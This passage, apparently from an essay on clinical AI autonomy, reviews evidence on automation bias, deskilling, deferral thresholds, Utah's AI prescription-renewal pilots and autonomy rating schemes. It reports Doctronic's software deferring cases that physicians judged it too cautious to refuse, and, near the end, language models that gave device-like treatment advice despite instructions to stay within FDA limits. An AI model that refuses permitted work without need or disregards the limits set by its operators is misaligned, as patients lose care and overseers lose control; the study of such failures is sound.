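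The trial had no group without advice, so the gap combines two effects. Some physicians may have adopted a wrong diagnosis that they would otherwise have avoided, while others may only have missed the help that correct advice gave the comparison group. The mammography figures have the same limitation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared their accuracy with and without advice. Correct advice made accurate decisions much more likely, and wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

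Hospitals may be able to reduce this harm by changing what doctors see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested such a change with 72 AI-trained physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged judgements by three language models from different families. The group that saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating depends on other models detecting the error, so it would probably help less with mistakes that all the models make.

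### Good advice refused and bad advice caught

Clinicians also reject good advice. In the sepsis simulation, they would have stopped almost a third of the safe doses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. The physicians evidently did not make full use of the model. This may be partly because doctors resent advice they feel they don't need. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis care, found that clinicians experienced friction when AI advised on straightforward decisions, such as treating low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors. They were more open to advice on decisions that left more to their discretion, such as how much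 fluid to give.

Evidence from ordinary practice also suggests that review catches errors. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly interpreted as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians caught three-quarters of the errors but accepted the rest, even though they had the tracing in front of them. In 10% of cases, the error led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

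The share of errors that people catch varies so much between these studies that a single figure for automation bias would mean little. Doctors stopped most of the extreme doses, while inexperienced radiologists rated four out of five mammograms wrongly after a wrong suggestion. An extreme dose conflicts with what a doctor knows about the patient, but a mammogram rating that is slightly too high or low may look reasonable. Review seems to work best against errors that clinicians could easily recognise without help, so subtle errors are a concern.

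### Loss of skill

A doctor's right to refuse advice is worth less if she loses the ability to judge the case herself. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues include this loss of skill in their areas of vigilance. The best-known evidence for it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

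*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

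The study cannot show that the AI caused the decline, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without it and had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Other changes over those months could have contributed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doubts that the adjustments removed all the differences between the earlier and later patients. She also notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal, so the time they take could strongly affect how many they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that workload could be responsible. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods.

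Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using AI on other days, and might have searched less carefully without it because they had grown used to it marking growths for them. Patients would be at risk either way, but a habit of inattention should be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

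| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly before and after the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the doctors were still using AI on other days.

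The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds of detection 24% lower than before. They also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had been taking part for about two years on average by the last phase, so improvement from ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI performed better later, but this retrospective study covered only six doctors.

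Researchers could test for deskilling more directly by randomly assigning doctors to use AI regularly or not at all, then comparing how well both groups perform without it. A sepsis trial would need to run for years, because the greatest concern is about junior doctors who have never managed fluids without an AI adviser.

### Logging reliance in routine care

Most of the experiments on advice used written or simulated cases in a single session. To learn whether doctors treat a system's output as only advice, a hospital would need to log how they respond to it in routine care, and separate the cases where the advice was right from those where it was wrong.

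For a random sample of decisions, the doctor could enter her intended dose before seeing the software's recommendation, and the software could then record the recommendation and the dose she ordered. In another random sample, the software could withhold its advice, with approval from an ethics committee, to show what doctors do without it. Later tests would often show whether advice about a diagnosis was right, but for sepsis doses the hospital would need a panel of specialists to judge each recommendation without knowing what the doctor chose, and the specialists would sometimes disagree.

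A good system rarely gives wrong advice, so the log would have to be large. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, a hospital would need to log about 2,000 decisions to collect 100 cases of wrong advice. Even then, its estimate of how often doctors accept wrong advice could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction.

If the log showed that doctors accepted right advice far more often than wrong advice, the system could accurately be called an adviser, even if they rarely overrode it. If they accepted both about equally often, their review would do little to protect patients, and the hospital should demand the same evidence of safety as it would for software that decides alone. The result could differ between wards and shifts, since a doctor who questions the advice on a quiet afternoon may accept all of it on a short-staffed night. The hospital should therefore also record when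 each decision was made and how busy the unit was.

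## How many cases can a system decide alone, and how safely?

If no clinician reviews a system's results, a hospital can't log whether anyone accepted or rejected them, but it can measure the share of cases the system decided alone. Some radiology researchers use this share to describe how far software can report scans autonomously. The measure is appealing because a system that decides 30% of cases alone seems more autonomous than one that decides 10%.

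People who define autonomy by the human's role have reason to object to measuring it by the share of cases a system decides alone. If software tells one patient in ten that her scan is normal and nobody checks, it has full authority over her case, even if a radiologist reads the other nine scans. They also disagree with developers about whether every extra case taken from clinicians adds risk. Developers can reply that their systems decide only the easy cases and pass the hard ones to clinicians. That reply depends on how well a system can tell easy cases from hard ones, which researchers can measure.

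### From a confidence score to coverage

In the simplest form of deferral, the model gives each case a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the developers choose a threshold, such as 0.98. The system decides every case that scores at least 0.98 and passes the rest to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = cases the system decides / all cases

error rate among kept cases = cases the system decides wrongly / cases the system decides

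A higher threshold lowers coverage. It should also lower the error rate if the model is right more often when its score is high. If its scores are just as high when it is wrong, coverage falls with no gain in safety. Level 3 in Festor and colleagues' scheme therefore depends on the system's scores reflecting its uncertainty.

Schuster distinguishes between abstaining because a case is ambiguous and abstaining because it is an outlier. A confidence score may detect only the ambiguous cases. Her example is a classifier that uses measurements of cell nuclei to judge whether a tumour is benign or malignant. An ambiguous tumour has measurements that are common in both classes, so its score should be low. An outlier is unlike the tumours in the training data, but the model may still place it far from the boundary between the classes and give it a high score. To catch outliers, developers need a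 separate check of how closely a case resembles the training data.

### Learning when to refuse

Developers can train a model only to give answers and then add a rule that blocks the uncertain ones, which Schuster calls attached abstention. In merged abstention, the model learns during training both to answer and to refuse. For example, training might assign a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right one, and a small amount c to a refusal. If the model has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so it should refuse whenever 1 − p is greater than c. With c at 0.02, it should answer only when it is at least 98% likely to be right. Because the model learns to answer and refuse together, training can focus on the cases it will answer.

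Schuster prefers merged abstention, partly because she thinks such a system can better explain why it abstained. A hospital might reasonably prefer an attached rule, because it could raise the threshold after a run of errors without retraining the model.

Neither method accounts for whether the person who receives the case will do any better. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a system on the expert's past decisions as well as the correct answers. The system should hand a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right. If the model has a 90% chance of being right about a faint shadow on a scan and the radiologist has an 80% chance, the system keeps the case despite some uncertainty. If the model has a 95% chance and the radiologist 99%, it defers.

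This makes better use of both, but it makes the system dependent on the people whose decisions it learned from. If trainees replace senior radiologists at night, the system will hand over cases that it should now decide itself. A tired radiologist with a long queue may also be less accurate than the records suggest.

### One thousand radiographs

An invented example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. A hospital takes 1,000 chest radiographs, of which 400 are normal and 600 abnormal. With a strict threshold, the software closes 120 as normal, including one that is abnormal, and leaves the other 880 to radiologists. With a looser threshold, it closes 240, including four abnormal ones.

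| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, out of 1,000 radiographs | 12% | 24% |
| Normal radiographs cleared, out of 400 | 29.8% | 59% |
| Wrong results, out of all those closed | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Abnormal radiographs missed, out of 600 | 0.17% | 0.67% |

With the strict threshold, the maker could truthfully advertise that its software closes almost 30% of normal radiographs and misses fewer than 1 in 500 abnormal ones. But radiologists would still have 88% of the work, and 1 in 120 of the patients whose scans the software closed would have something wrong. This error rate among closed cases matters most to a patient with a normal result. The miss rate is lower mainly because it is a share of all abnormal radiographs, most of which the software left to radiologists.

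The averages also understate the risk of loosening the threshold. Three of the extra 120 radiographs are abnormal, an error rate of 2.5%, or three times the rate in the first 120. A hospital that wants more coverage should look at the errors among the cases it would add.

Coverage also depends on the patients. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 mostly healthy people, with 950 normal radiographs and 50 abnormal ones, and the software at its strict threshold clears the same share of each kind as before. It would clear about 283 radiographs, and fewer than 1 in 3,000 of those results would be wrong. Coverage would more than double and the error rate would fall, with no change to the software or its authority. Coverage is therefore useful for planning work in one clinic but a poor way to rank the autonomy of products tested in different places.

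### Retinal screening

The 2018 trial of IDx-DR by Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists supplied a usable reference diagnosis for 852 of them. The system returned a result for 819 of those 852 (96.1%) and could not grade the pictures of the other 33. Among the 819, it detected 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild retinopathy (about 87%) and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 without it (about 90%).

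Coverage is 96% if every result counts. But a positive result sends the patient to a specialist, so the system closed only the 581 cases with a negative result, or 68% of the 852. Of those 581 results, 25 (4.3%) were wrong. A trial that reported only accuracy among gradable pictures would leave out the 33 patients without a result. If all of them had the disease, the system would have detected only 75% of the diseased participants. The clinic can reduce the risk of missing disease in these patients by referring everyone whose pictures remain unreadable, as long as they attend.

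Later trials tested the system's effect on care as well as its accuracy. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to either an AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic or education and a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the 83 in the other group.

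Much of this difference probably comes from doing the examination during a visit the patient was already making. A clinic that took the photographs and sent them to a human reader might examine almost as many people, though patients would wait longer for a result. Of the 25 people in the AI group with an abnormal result, 16 went on to see an eye specialist and 9 did not. A study that ends when the system returns its result would count those nine as successes, even though they were no closer to treatment.

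In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 105 clinic days at a busy eye clinic in Bangladesh to use the AI's results or not, with 993 patients in all. On AI days, each specialist completed 1.59 patient visits an hour, against 1.14 on other days, an increase of 40%. The trial measured throughput and did not follow patients long enough to show whether more of them kept their sight. Abràmoff founded the system's manufacturer and is an author of both this trial and the one in young people, so independent replication would be valuable.

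### Normal chest radiographs

Software that reports normal chest radiographs on its own has a narrower job, because it passes on any radiograph it can't classify as normal with high confidence. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial product on radiographs from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which were normal. Working alone, the product would have correctly reported 120 of the 429 normal radiographs (28%) as normal, but also 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones.

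The software's sensitivity for abnormal radiographs was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports. It labelled 1,399 of the 1,529 radiographs as possibly abnormal, including most of the normal ones, so high sensitivity was to be expected. The 130 radiographs it would have closed are a fairer test of its safety. Ten of these (7.7%) had some abnormality, though only one had a critical finding. Whether 7.7% is acceptable depends on what the other nine findings were and whether a radiologist would have acted on them.

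The study was retrospective, so the software's results did not affect any patient's care and nobody could observe the consequences of a miss. The product, ChestLink, had already received European certification for autonomous reporting in 2022. Coverage in the Danish sample was only 8.5%, partly because these hospitals had many sick patients. It would probably be higher in an outpatient clinic.

### Blood pressure during surgery

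Coverage is harder to define for a machine that adjusts a drug continuously, because there are no separate cases to decide. The closest equivalent is the share of the operation during which the machine sets the dose without anyone stepping in.

Festor and colleagues cite a randomised trial in patients having abdominal surgery, *Automated closed-loop versus manually controlled norepinephrine infusion* (Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues, 2021). A controller read blood pressure and adjusted a vasopressor by itself in one group, while staff adjusted it by hand in the other. Patients had low blood pressure for about 2% of the operation with the controller and about 15% with manual adjustment.

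The machine made nearly all the dosing decisions and did better than people at a task that demands constant small corrections. But the trial had only 30 patients, and the result concerns blood pressure rather than survival. An anaesthetist was also present throughout, which is why Festor and colleagues place such systems at level 2, and the trial does not show what would happen without one.

### Prescription renewal in Utah

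Utah is testing whether it can withdraw human review in stages. In January 2026 it announced a programme for renewing prescriptions with software from Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in these decisions. The state waived its own rules on who may prescribe, and according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

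The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the procedure. A patient proves her identity online and photographs the label of her medicine. The software compares the label with records of filled prescriptions held by the Surescripts network. It then asks the patient about side effects, new illnesses, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine still works. If its guidelines support renewal, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is too complex. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

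The original plan had three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician would review every decision before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software would send renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians would review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample, but the signed agreement requires review of every decision.

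The state has since tightened the requirements for moving to the second phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 filled prescriptions within each group of medicines, and must still approve the move. Under the old rule, many successful renewals of allergy tablets could have counted as evidence about renewing blood thinners.

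The published results cover the first five months, when a physician still approved every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the other 9%, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and that in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate.

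The 72% is therefore the coverage the software would have had without review, and the 91% and 97% are two measures of how often it was right. The 97% is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second physicians had also checked the renewals that the first had approved, they might have objected to some of them.

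Both figures also depend on the software's questions, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information it had gathered and could miss a problem it never asked about. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

Physicians thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. The state called overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome" and said it was in no hurry to see it reduced. This is sensible, because the added approvals would come from the cases where the software's confidence was lowest. But deferral can also do harm. A patient who gives up when the software does not approve her request, and then runs out of blood pressure tablets, might never appear in the safety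 reports.

After about three months, the office wrote in a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In analyses that Doctronic supplied, disagreements between the software and physicians were rated from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Because physicians were approving every prescription, the lack of incidents shows that the software and physicians were safe together, and the decisions that physicians stopped are better evidence about the software itself.

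Even a study that records no serious harm cannot rule out rare cases. If none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. This is the upper 95% confidence limit, by convention approximated as 3 divided by the number of patients. With 1,000 patients, the limit falls to 0.3%, or 300 serious harms per 100,000 patients.

Monthly sampling would be slow to find such harms. Suppose that 1 renewal in 1,000 is seriously wrong and the system handles 1,000 a month. A 10% sample would have about a 10% chance of including a serious error in any given month, and a 30% chance of missing every one for a year. Reports from patients and pharmacists would help, but a patient who has a stroke may not connect it with an automated renewal two months earlier.

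### The dispute over Utah's drug list

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. It asked the state to suspend the programme. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), mainly because a physician was reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection to the first phase but not to the later phases, when the software would send prescriptions before anyone had looked at them.

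Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, argues that renewal is not a low-risk administrative task, because the patient's condition may have changed or a blood test may be overdue. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly agrees. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accepts that up-to-date records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the programme covers. An emergency doctor may also lack the patient's records, but she can examine the patient.

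The office nevertheless decided not to require the software to obtain a full health record, and gave two main reasons. First, many ordinary renewals already rely on little information, as when a busy clinic approves requests from a queue or a Utah pharmacist gives an emergency refill. Second, the list of about 190 drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring, so a full record would improve safety only modestly.

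The second reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, because the original list evidently did not exclude every drug for which missing information could be dangerous. The office also proposes that patients should have current laboratory results on file if they take the blood thinner apixaban, and a recent blood test if they take the diuretic chlorthalidone, both of which are on the list. The office wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, removed, and the state has since removed it along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

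### Does risk grow with autonomy?

The drug list shows that risk can vary greatly while autonomy stays the same. The software follows the same steps and needs the same human approval whether it renews an allergy tablet or apixaban, but a wrong renewal of apixaban could cause a fatal bleed.

A newer programme in Utah makes the point from the other direction. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), the company Nolla Health began offering AI-generated acne prescriptions on 5 October. Its software grades the patient's acne from a scan of the face, chooses a treatment and sends the prescription. On a profile of functions, it is more autonomous than Doctronic's, which only continues what a doctor began. Yet the state requires fewer reviews before it acts alone:

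| | Doctronic, original plan | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| A physician reviews before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample after that | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

The difference makes sense if risk depends mostly on the task. Nolla can choose only from eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm grows and becomes harder to undo. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes pilots by two other companies, one for medication refills and one for pelvic floor therapy, that follow a similar pattern of phased review.

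Safety also depends on which patients use the system and what other care they have. The office cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. These patients may gain the most from easy renewals because they may otherwise go without the drug, but they are also the least likely to have a doctor who would notice a mistake. The National Engineering Policy Centre recommends that autonomous systems operate only within a "safety envelope", a defined boundary with human oversight at critical points. A drug list sets part of that boundary, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice if a patient's kidneys begin to fail.

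Autonomy still adds some risk of its own, because it removes a check. Suppose software advises on 1,000 cases and is wrong in 20, and clinicians who review the advice catch three-quarters of the errors. Five errors reach patients. Now suppose the software decides alone in the 300 cases where its confidence is highest, with an error rate of 0.5%, and clinicians review the other 700 as before. All 1.5 expected errors among the 300 reach patients, along with a quarter of the 18.5 among the 700. The total is about 6.1, roughly one more error per 1,000 cases than when clinicians review everything.

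The clinicians also have 300 fewer cases to review. If they use the time to review the remaining 700 more carefully and catch 85% of the errors instead of 75%, the total falls to about 4.3, lower than when they reviewed everything. If the hospital cuts their hours instead, the extra error remains. The break-even catch rate in this example is about 81%, so to know whether greater coverage has made its patients less safe, a hospital has to measure how well its clinicians handle the cases the software passes on.

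## Do the methods of assessment agree?

An assessor can give the same clinical system a level, a profile, a billing category and a list of what the system learned for itself. These ratings might measure one quantity on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, in which case a hospital could convert between them and use whichever was convenient. Or they might measure different things that are all called "autonomy", in which case no conversion exists.

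The schemes have common origins, which gives some reason to expect them to measure a single quantity and give related answers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces Sheridan's ten levels, the basis of the four functions, to work on controlling undersea equipment remotely. According to Nagy and Haidegger, the six-level scale for surgical robots is a simplified version of IEC's functions.

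If the schemes measure the same quantity, they should never rank two systems in opposite orders. Similarly, two working thermometers can show different numbers, but both will show the same room as the warmer of two.

### Three systems under four schemes

The table classifies the retinal screener IDx-DR, the AI Clinician used as a sepsis adviser, and ChestLink, which reports chest radiographs that it classes as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. Festor and colleagues rate the AI Clinician as level 1. The other entries are interpretations of each scheme's definitions made for this comparison, not ratings published by the scheme's creators, and another assessor could dispute several of them.

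| Scheme | IDx-DR | AI Clinician as adviser | ChestLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of Festor and colleagues (0 to 4) | 3: no specialist checks its results, and people deal with the pictures it cannot read | 1: it recommends doses and a doctor decides | 3: it closes some cases alone and passes uncertain ones to a radiologist |
| Monitor, generate, select, execute | Monitors and selects: it reads the pictures and picks one of two fixed results | Monitors and generates: it reads the record and proposes doses | Monitors every case, but selects only in the cases it closes |
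| Appendix S (2026) | Autonomous, Level I: its result comes with a referral that a clinician carries out | Autonomous, Level I: it recommends specific doses that a doctor accepts or rejects | Autonomous, probably Level I: it concludes that a radiograph is normal, and the doctor who ordered it decides what to do next |
| What the system worked out for itself | Fairly little: its detectors look for signs that doctors had already identified | A lot: it learned a dosing policy that no doctor wrote | Probably fairly little: people fixed its possible answers, and such software usually learns from labelled images |

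Of the three systems, the AI Clinician ranks last by level but first by how much it worked out for itself. Two scales for the same quantity could not rank it so differently, so the two schemes measure different things. Appendix S cannot rank the systems because it puts all three in one category, but it is meant for billing.

The IDx-DR entry is the least certain because its level depends on whether its result counts as advice or as a decision, which more data on its accuracy would not settle. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* places IDx-DR at "full automation", the top level of a different scale.

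ChestLink raises a different problem because its role changes from case to case. The legal analysis *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* has a category for "partially automated" systems, which take the medical decision but ask for human input in some cases. This category describes ChestLink better than a single level of autonomy does, but a hospital would still need to know how many cases require that input.

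### Level 1 and "autonomous, Level I"

The sharpest disagreement in the table is over the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues place it at the lowest level that involves any AI, but it can count as autonomous under Appendix S. Neither classification is a mistake, because they use different criteria. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, which explains the original billing categories, says they describe the machine's work relative to the physician's. Software that calculates a dose does work a doctor would otherwise do, even if the doctor then rejects the result. Festor and colleagues instead rank the system by who makes the final decision, and that is still the doctor.

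Either label alone could still mislead a hospital. A manager who reads "autonomous" might conclude that no doctor needs to review the doses, while one who reads "level 1" might ask for too little evidence of safety. The AMA wants recommendations at every autonomous level to have clinical utility and demonstrated validity, and it calls reporting the parameters behind them "essential". The AI Clinician has the right kind of output for the autonomous category but has not yet been shown to improve patients' outcomes, so an application for a billing code might well fail.

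A change in the wording of a system's output can change its classification under one scheme but not another. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside system that predicts whether a patient will need vasopressors or a ventilator, or will die in intensive care. Its developers give reasons for treating it as a moderate-risk device: it informs doctors, who must review its output, and it issues no orders. They also give reasons against, including that its written summaries may name a specific drug, which brings the system closer to driving the decision. Under Festor and colleagues' scheme, it would be at level 1 whether or not it names a drug. Under Appendix S, a risk score alone looks augmentative, while a summary that recommends a particular drug could be autonomous.

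European device law has a similar difficulty. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law separates informing a decision from driving it by the software's intended purpose, not by people's behaviour. The law also ranks software by possible harm. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default, but moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A sepsis adviser could therefore be in a high class but have a low level of autonomy.

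### Surveys of many systems

Three groups of researchers have each applied a scheme to a large set of systems. One group, led by David Lyell, devised its own scheme, which Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* summarises. An assistive device's work overlaps with the clinician's, as when both look for cancers on a mammogram, and the clinician decides. A device that provides autonomous information supplies something, such as a measurement of heart rhythm, that the clinician uses without repeating the work. A device that provides an autonomous decision makes the decision, and either the clinician or the device can act on it.

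| Survey | Systems rated | Result | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning devices that the FDA approved up to February 2020 (Macquarie University) | 49 | 23 assistive, 12 autonomous information, 14 autonomous decision | Two, working independently | 0.97 |
| Surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 (*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*) | 49 | 42 at level 1, 4 at level 2, 3 at level 3 | One researcher screened the records and identified the robots | None reported |
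| Studies of predictive and prescriptive healthcare software (Lopes and colleagues) | 24 of 43 | 3 at level 4, 10 at level 5, 11 at level 7 | Two researchers extracted the data | None reported |

The figure of 0.97 is an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the devices and not from the raters:

intraclass correlation = variation between devices / total variation in ratings

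A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The two Macquarie raters also recorded the most advanced function that each device automated, and their agreement on this was lower, at 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.82). They settled their disagreements by discussion. Even with written definitions, the two specialists found it harder to agree on whether a device had analysed information or made a decision than on whether a clinician had to confirm its output.

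The 0.97 agreement shows that people can apply a simple role-based scheme consistently. But the raters belonged to the team that devised the scheme, and they worked from FDA documents whose wording often determines the classification, for example by stating that the clinician keeps ultimate responsibility for the diagnosis. Two people who read the same label should usually agree. Their agreement doesn't show whether clinicians use the device as the label describes.

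Most of the 14 autonomous-decision devices were triage programs, which alert radiologists to scans with suspected urgent findings such as a stroke. A radiologist still reads every scan. Software that sorts scans by urgency is at level 2 of 5 on the radiology scale of Ghuwalewala and colleagues, but the Macquarie team put it in their top category. The higher rating is defensible for ordering the queue, which the software decides, and the lower one for diagnosis, which is left to the radiologist.

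A follow-up, *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* (2025), applied the Macquarie levels to 104 devices that the FDA approved between May 2021 and April 2023. It classed 52% as assistive, 27% as autonomous information and 21% as autonomous decision. The shares in the earlier survey were 47%, 24% and 29%. The fall in the share of autonomous-decision devices is small enough to be chance, but the figures show no sign that approved devices were becoming more autonomous. Both samples are too old to be a good guide to today's agents.

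### Where the surveys disagree

The survey of surgical robots conflicts with the FDA's description of them. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that every system it has cleared needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. The survey nevertheless placed seven robots above level 1, including TSolution One, which designs a plan for the patient's knee or hip and mills the bone while the surgeon watches.

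The review puts TSolution One at level 3 because the robot acts on a plan that the surgeon has approved. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone-milling robots of this type, and the lasers used in eye surgery, at level 4. *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (Prat, Francos and colleagues, 2026) states that no commercial surgical robot has reached level 4 or 5. It describes robots at those levels as setting their own goals and constraints, which is stricter than the review's level 4, where the surgeon still approves the plan. "Level 4" therefore has at least three meanings within one specialty. These scales probably measure the same thing, but nobody has calibrated them against each other.

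Documents can also differ on whether a robot has machine-learning features. FDA submissions described such features in two of the 49 robots, but manufacturers advertised them in three others whose FDA summaries did not mention them. An assessor checking what those three robots learned for themselves would get a different answer from the company's website than from the FDA summary.

The ratings by Lopes and colleagues are the weakest of the three sets. They could not assign a level to 19 of their 43 studies, often because nobody had put the software into use. Of the 11 systems at level 7, where a machine acts and then informs the user, six came from case studies that only tested algorithms on data, so those systems had not acted on anything. The other 24 studies were rated too loosely to be good evidence for the clear rise in autonomy over the years that Lopes and colleagues report.

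### Why language models strain every scheme

All these surveys assume that a product has one rating. This is reasonable for IDx-DR, which its makers locked before release. But the autonomy of a system built on a large language model can change even if the model doesn't, because it depends largely on which tools the system can use, what permission it has to use them, and how the hospital sets it up.

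Suppose a hospital introduces a model into sepsis care in stages. At first the model summarises a patient's record when asked. Later it can also search guidelines and propose a dose, and then prepare an order for the doctor to sign. Finally, an administrator changes a setting so that the doctor has to sign only for doses above a limit. The system was at level 1 on Festor and colleagues' scale until that last change, because a doctor decided on every dose. For doses below the limit, it is now at level 3, and its Appendix S category has gone from assistive at the start to autonomous, Level III.

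An assessor would therefore have to rate each configuration, and there can be many. If an agent has ten tools, and each can be off, on with approval, or on without approval, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations. Most would make no practical difference, but the assessor has to find the ones that do.

Categories based on output or intended use are also hard to apply to language models. A conventional device has a fixed set of outputs, whereas a language model may give a likelihood in one reply and recommend a treatment in the next. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular models to stay within the FDA's rules for software that is exempt from device regulation. The models still readily gave the kind of advice that would make them devices, which shows that instructing a model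 does not reliably keep a product in its intended category. Developers have since replaced those models, so the result does not show how often current ones would give such advice.

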